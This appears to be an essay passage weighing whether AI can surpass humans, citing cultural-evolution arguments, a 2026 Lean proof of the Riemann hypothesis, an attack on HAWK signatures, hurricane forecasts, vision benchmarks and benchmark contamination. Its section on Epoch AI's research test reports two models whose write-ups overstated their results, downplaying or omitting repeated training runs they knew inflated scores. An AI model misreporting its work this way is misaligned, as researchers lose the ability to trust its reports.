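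The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls a society a "collective brain". One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, fed them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. When the explorers later prepared nardoo on their own, they left out steps that make it safe to eat, and they probably poisoned themselves slowly before they died. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they hadn't inherited the method.

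Henrich also argues that the size of the collective brain matters. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher at a difficult skill, and a few end up better. If one pupil in a thousand improves on the method, a population of 10,000 gets about ten improvements per generation, while a band of 100 gets about one every ten generations. Henrich used this idea to explain why Tasmanians stopped making some tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, though other researchers dispute this account.

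A group can reason in a way that none of its members do. Griffiths compares culture to a statistical method called a particle filter. Suppose half the people in a valley believe that it rains on 80% of spring days, and the other half believe 20%. It rains. If young people choose their teachers in proportion to how well each belief predicted the weather, 80% of the next generation will hold the first belief. After another rainy day and another generation, 94% will. These are the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives, but nobody in the valley has to calculate anything or hold more than one belief.

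In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans extended this view to AI. They described large models as a cultural and social technology that, like writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, helps people use what others have learned. On this view, asking whether a language model is more intelligent than a person is a bit like asking whether a library is. A library contains more knowledge than any one person has, but all of it came from people.

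If this is right, it undermines the argument for superhuman AI in two ways. First, the evidence about individual brains would be largely irrelevant, because a machine would have to compete with millions of people who learn from one another. Second, a model whose answers seem to cover more than any one expert knows might only be giving its users access to what many experts have already found out. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually the output became nonsense. This suggests that a culture consisting only of models that learn from one another would decay.

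### Whether machines can add to culture

Some of this objection also supports the claim that AI can exceed humans. If culture is what makes people so capable, machines have an unusually good way to acquire it, because a single model can learn from far more text than anyone could read. Machines can also form groups, and copies of a program can share what they learn more directly than people can.

Another reason Chollet gave for thinking that machines need culture is that children who grow up in the wild never develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky compares this to vision, which doesn't develop properly in animals raised in the dark. Animals evolved in the presence of light, so there was no selection for eyes that could develop without it. Humans likewise evolved growing up among other people. This explains why children need company, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system would.

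Machines have added new knowledge in Go, where AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge without studying human games. Yudkowsky argues that people also taught themselves, since they had no older civilisation to learn from. The comparison is fair, but people took thousands of years to do it, and experiments don't always give a result as clear as a win or loss in Go. Kelly points out that nobody can cure cancer just by reading everything written about it and thinking hard, because the answer depends on experiments that people haven't done yet.

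The models that solved open problems in mathematics in 2026 also added something new. They had learned from human text and worked on problems that people had posed, but the cultural view implies that no human mathematician works unaided either, so it would be unfair to demand that machines do. The fair test is whether a machine that has inherited human culture contributes more to it than a person who has inherited the same culture.

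Machines could fail the harder test of keeping a culture growing after people stop contributing. The models in Shumailov's experiment only copied texts, and nothing selected the better ones, so they were like young people in a valley who choose their teachers at random. In mathematics, a checker that rejects false proofs would provide selection. In law, fashion or manners, an idea succeeds only if people adopt it, so machines can't do the selecting by themselves.

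A culture also needs variety. If everyone in the valley had started out believing that it rains on 20% of spring days, no amount of rain would have changed the next generation's belief, because there would have been no better teachers to choose. A million copies of one model could have the same problem, and might produce new ideas more like one person than like a society.

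## What AI systems do today

By December 2026, AI systems had solved problems that the best people in several fields had failed to solve. Such a result is more direct evidence for premise 4 than any comparison of brains, if someone has checked it and the AI did the difficult part.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

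when s is greater than 1, and which he extended to complex numbers. He conjectured that wherever the function equals zero, apart from s = −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000. If Riemann was right, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

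On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The code might still prove something subtly different from the hypothesis, or the checking program might have a bug. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, dealt with both risks. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths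 groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof is therefore correct, although ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt remarked that no human understood it yet. People may not have to read all 17 million lines to understand it. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the original, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed that version too.

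Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes his note about the work. He says that he set out to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem and steered the work to the right analogous case. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did most of the rest. Mathematicians had been choosing directions for 167 years without getting a proof, which suggests that Claude did the part people couldn't.

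A person may also have proved the hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If it holds up, Claude's advantage on this problem will look more like speed. But people were presumably not about to solve all the other long-standing open problems that have been solved since September. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* puts their number in the hundreds.

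### Signatures, storms and old letters

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let people confirm who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist even quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure strength in powers of two, so if breaking a key used to take 2¹²⁸ steps, it now takes 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). They had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal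 is good evidence that it works.

Hurricane forecasts can be checked against what the storms did. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares Google DeepMind's hurricane model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of the year's storms more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. If an official five-day forecast was 200 miles out, a 30% improvement would bring the error down to 140 miles. This is a harder test than it looks, because the official forecasters already use AI models and count DeepMind's among their best tools (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, November 2026). But the comparison covers only part of one season.

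People also used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026. According to AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026), the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said most of the ciphers on it had been solved since mid-September.

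A decoded message is easy to check because a wrong key almost never produces readable text. If a cipher swaps each letter for another, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but some 30 letters of English are usually enough to rule out all but one. Many historical ciphers are more complicated and need more text. Of these four results, the ciphers are still the weakest evidence of superhuman ability, since some may have stayed unsolved only because few people had tried.

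Successes get announced more often than failures, and nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. This hardly matters for a proof, because one correct attempt settles the question, but it matters a great deal in work that has to go right every time.

### Whether this already counts as general intelligence

In February 2026, before any of these results, a philosopher of physics, a computer scientist, a linguist and a data ethicist argued that AI already matches people (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They point out that we judge whether other people understand by accumulating evidence from what they say and do, without ever looking inside their heads.

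Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three tiers of evidence used by Chen and colleagues. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had reached the expert tier, and that this was enough, since hardly anyone makes such breakthroughs. The Riemann proof arguably puts Claude in the superhuman tier for mathematics.

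They also answer several objections, some of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes. Models need far more data than children, but someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays no worse than someone who took one. Models don't set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever talked to us by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent.

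Philosophers replied in the comments on the same page. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it biased to expect a machine to do the things humans do with their bodies. Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, so he is a poor example of intelligence without either. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticizes the article for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they were the same. Story's objection seems correct, but it leaves a narrower claim about tasks that don't require a body. The answer about chess masters holds for those tasks, because it concerns how good someone is, not how they became good.

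Tim Maudlin replies that good answers don't prove intelligence, and he revives Block's idea of a machine that looks up all its answers to show this. He thinks it is reasonable to want more evidence of intelligence from a machine than from a person. Similarly, a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple in a grocer's shop grew on a tree, but it would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making things that look like apples.

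Alfredo Vannacci makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind* (*Nature*, 2026). He says Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. He argues that we know what produces a model's behaviour, even though we don't fully know what produces a person's. Engineers designed the model to predict tokens from statistics, and in his view that explains its behaviour without any mention of intelligence. To establish AGI, he argues, one would have to find behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

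No machine could meet Vannacci's criterion, however capable it was, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does. If premise 1 is true, the same goes for people. Once neuroscientists fully explained the brain, the criterion would imply that humans had never shown intelligence either. It is also doubtful that "it predicts tokens" is a sufficient explanation, since it explains how Claude found its proof about as well as "his neurons fired" explains how Alpöge found the starting point. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that people built these systems without understanding why they succeeded.

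Maudlin's argument is harder to dismiss, and it applies to performance as well as intelligence. We can be almost certain that someone who passes a law exam can count the mugs on a table, because we know what other abilities such people have. We know much less about which abilities occur together in a machine, so we need to test each one separately.

### Scoring one ability at a time

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues take this approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, from the theory of human intelligence that grew out of Carroll's hierarchy. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

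GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for visual processing and zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now out of date, so their total scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is more informative. A few months later, Chen and colleagues judged a similar pattern to be general intelligence because they count strong performance in many fields as enough, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require every ability on the list.

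The total can't show how close a machine is to superhuman AI, because each ability's contribution is capped at 10%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have added nothing to its score. The total also hides how a missing ability affects the others. As Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. Without a good way of keeping notes, it might be useless in a year-long job even if it could do brilliant consulting work for an afternoon.

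### Counting coffee mugs

Models other than GPT-5 also do poorly on vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so a model can't do well by getting only one version right.

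On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

An error rate of a few percent matters in long jobs because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will finish without an error only 54% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them.

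Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in a way that makes models look worse than they are in everyday use. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to fail each starting question, and the failure had to seem absurd. A test of human vision built the same way would be full of optical illusions, and people would do badly on it. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. It does show that a system that is among the best at mathematics can fail at something a child can do, which almost never happens with people.

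Other tests also find that vision is a weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions on seven kinds of perception, and was designed so that the evidence that people can answer them didn't depend on how models performed. Models still showed consistent weaknesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 24 models tried 522 visual puzzles and got just over two-thirds wrong on the first attempt. In 94% of the failures, the main cause was misreading what the scene showed or missing what it implied. With still images, for example, models often misjudged which way something was facing, or assumed that two things were lined up in space because they overlapped in the picture.

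The models also tended to make the same mistakes. On puzzles that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Taking a vote among several models would therefore not help much.

Changes in wording cause similar problems, at least for weaker models. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports tests in which models were asked each question in several phrasings. On a set of school mathematics problems, median accuracy was 93.8%, but the median share of problems that a model solved in every phrasing was 77.8%. These were not the best systems available, since the median model scored below 3% on a test of factual recall.

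### A training method the models did not find

Results in AI research are harder to judge than attempts at mathematical problems, but they bear directly on Good's idea of machines that design better machines. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new way to improve a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no access to the internet. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the human researchers' paper.

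Neither came close. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and Epoch's adjustment for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Each model had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can raise the best score by chance. Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. Both models noted in their recorded reasoning that this would inflate their results, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A researcher who uses such a model has to check everything it reports, which offsets some of the benefit.

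Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seem to have learned about the human method in training but still didn't match its score. If so, a lack of ideas can't fully explain their lower scores, because they already had the idea and carried it out less well than its inventors.

This is a single task, and Epoch chose the human method because it had worked. Most attempts to invent a training method presumably fail, even when good researchers make them, so the models fell short of a successful team but might not have fallen short of a typical one. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that these scores are far better than models would have managed a year earlier. But other evidence also suggests that models fall short at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions whose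 answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies a lack of creativity and judgement as current limitations.

One likely reason Claude could do so much of the Riemann proof but not this is that the proof gave it better feedback. Lean accepts or rejects each step immediately, and never by chance, whereas a training run takes hours and returns a noisy score, so a researcher has to judge which ideas deserve another run. In the proof, Alpöge also supplied some of that judgement himself.

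### Leaked tests and new problems

Landgrebe and Smith doubt AI systems' high benchmark scores. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, because a high score may then reflect memorization instead of reasoning. They discuss SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, which includes private code to limit contamination. Landgrebe and Smith admit that some of the gap arose because the new problems were longer and harder.

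Contamination is also hard to rule out. A review of 55 studies concluded that no detection method is reliable in all conditions. Even a ranking with fresh questions can mislead. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best, which has the same effect as Fable 5's repeated training runs.

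Some of these faults make models look worse than they are. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected programs that worked, and this kind of fault can't explain a high score.

Problems that had no known answer provide the best reply to the charge of contamination. Claude couldn't have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had published, or an attack on HAWK that two years of review had missed, and GPT-6 Astra couldn't have looked up the meaning of a letter that nobody had decoded.

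These results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. They could answer that mathematics and ciphers obey fixed rules, and that their prediction was about complex, non-ergodic systems. That answer could cover three of the four results, but weather is one of their own examples of a complex system, and the model DeepMind published in August 2026 was trained on storms from before that year. They do allow that partial models of complex systems can work for limited purposes, and predicting a storm's path is a limited purpose. But a machine with good enough partial models for enough limited purposes would be superhuman in many domains, even if it couldn't model any complex system as a whole.

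They make a similar concession about programming in a footnote, calling language models very effective as long as people review the output carefully.

### What the record settles

The stronger reading of premise 4 is already true in some domains. People have built machines that go beyond what the best people had achieved in number theory and cryptanalysis, and that predict the paths of hurricanes better than the official forecasters. Arguments about brains or computability therefore cannot show that exceeding humans in these domains is impossible.

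These results don't show that any one system is superhuman across many domains. DeepMind's hurricane model can't prove theorems, and its success doesn't make Claude a better forecaster. Claude models found both the Riemann proof and the attack on HAWK, which is impressive breadth compared with AlphaGo's, but the two results come from neighbouring fields. Both fields involve symbols, and in both a person or a program can check an answer far more easily than find it. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend much further, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nothing so far rules this out, and robots' performance on housework fits it fairly well.

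Premise 3 also has only partial support. Engineers have built machines that match or beat part of what human thinking achieves, but these machines fail at some tasks with pictures and at open-ended research, so whether machines can match the full range is unproven. These results provide almost no evidence about premise 1. A machine can find a proof by a different process from the one humans use, so its success doesn't show that a physical mechanism produces human thinking.

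Engineers also needed little theory of how minds work to build these systems. Some of their tools came from the study of minds. Artificial neural networks descend from a simplified model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, and reinforcement learning borrowed from psychologists' work on how animals learn from reward. But to build Claude, developers trained networks, measured the results and kept what worked, rather than writing down how a mathematician thinks and programming Claude to do the same. In number theory, at least, they didn't need the complete psychology that Aleksander thought would have to come first.
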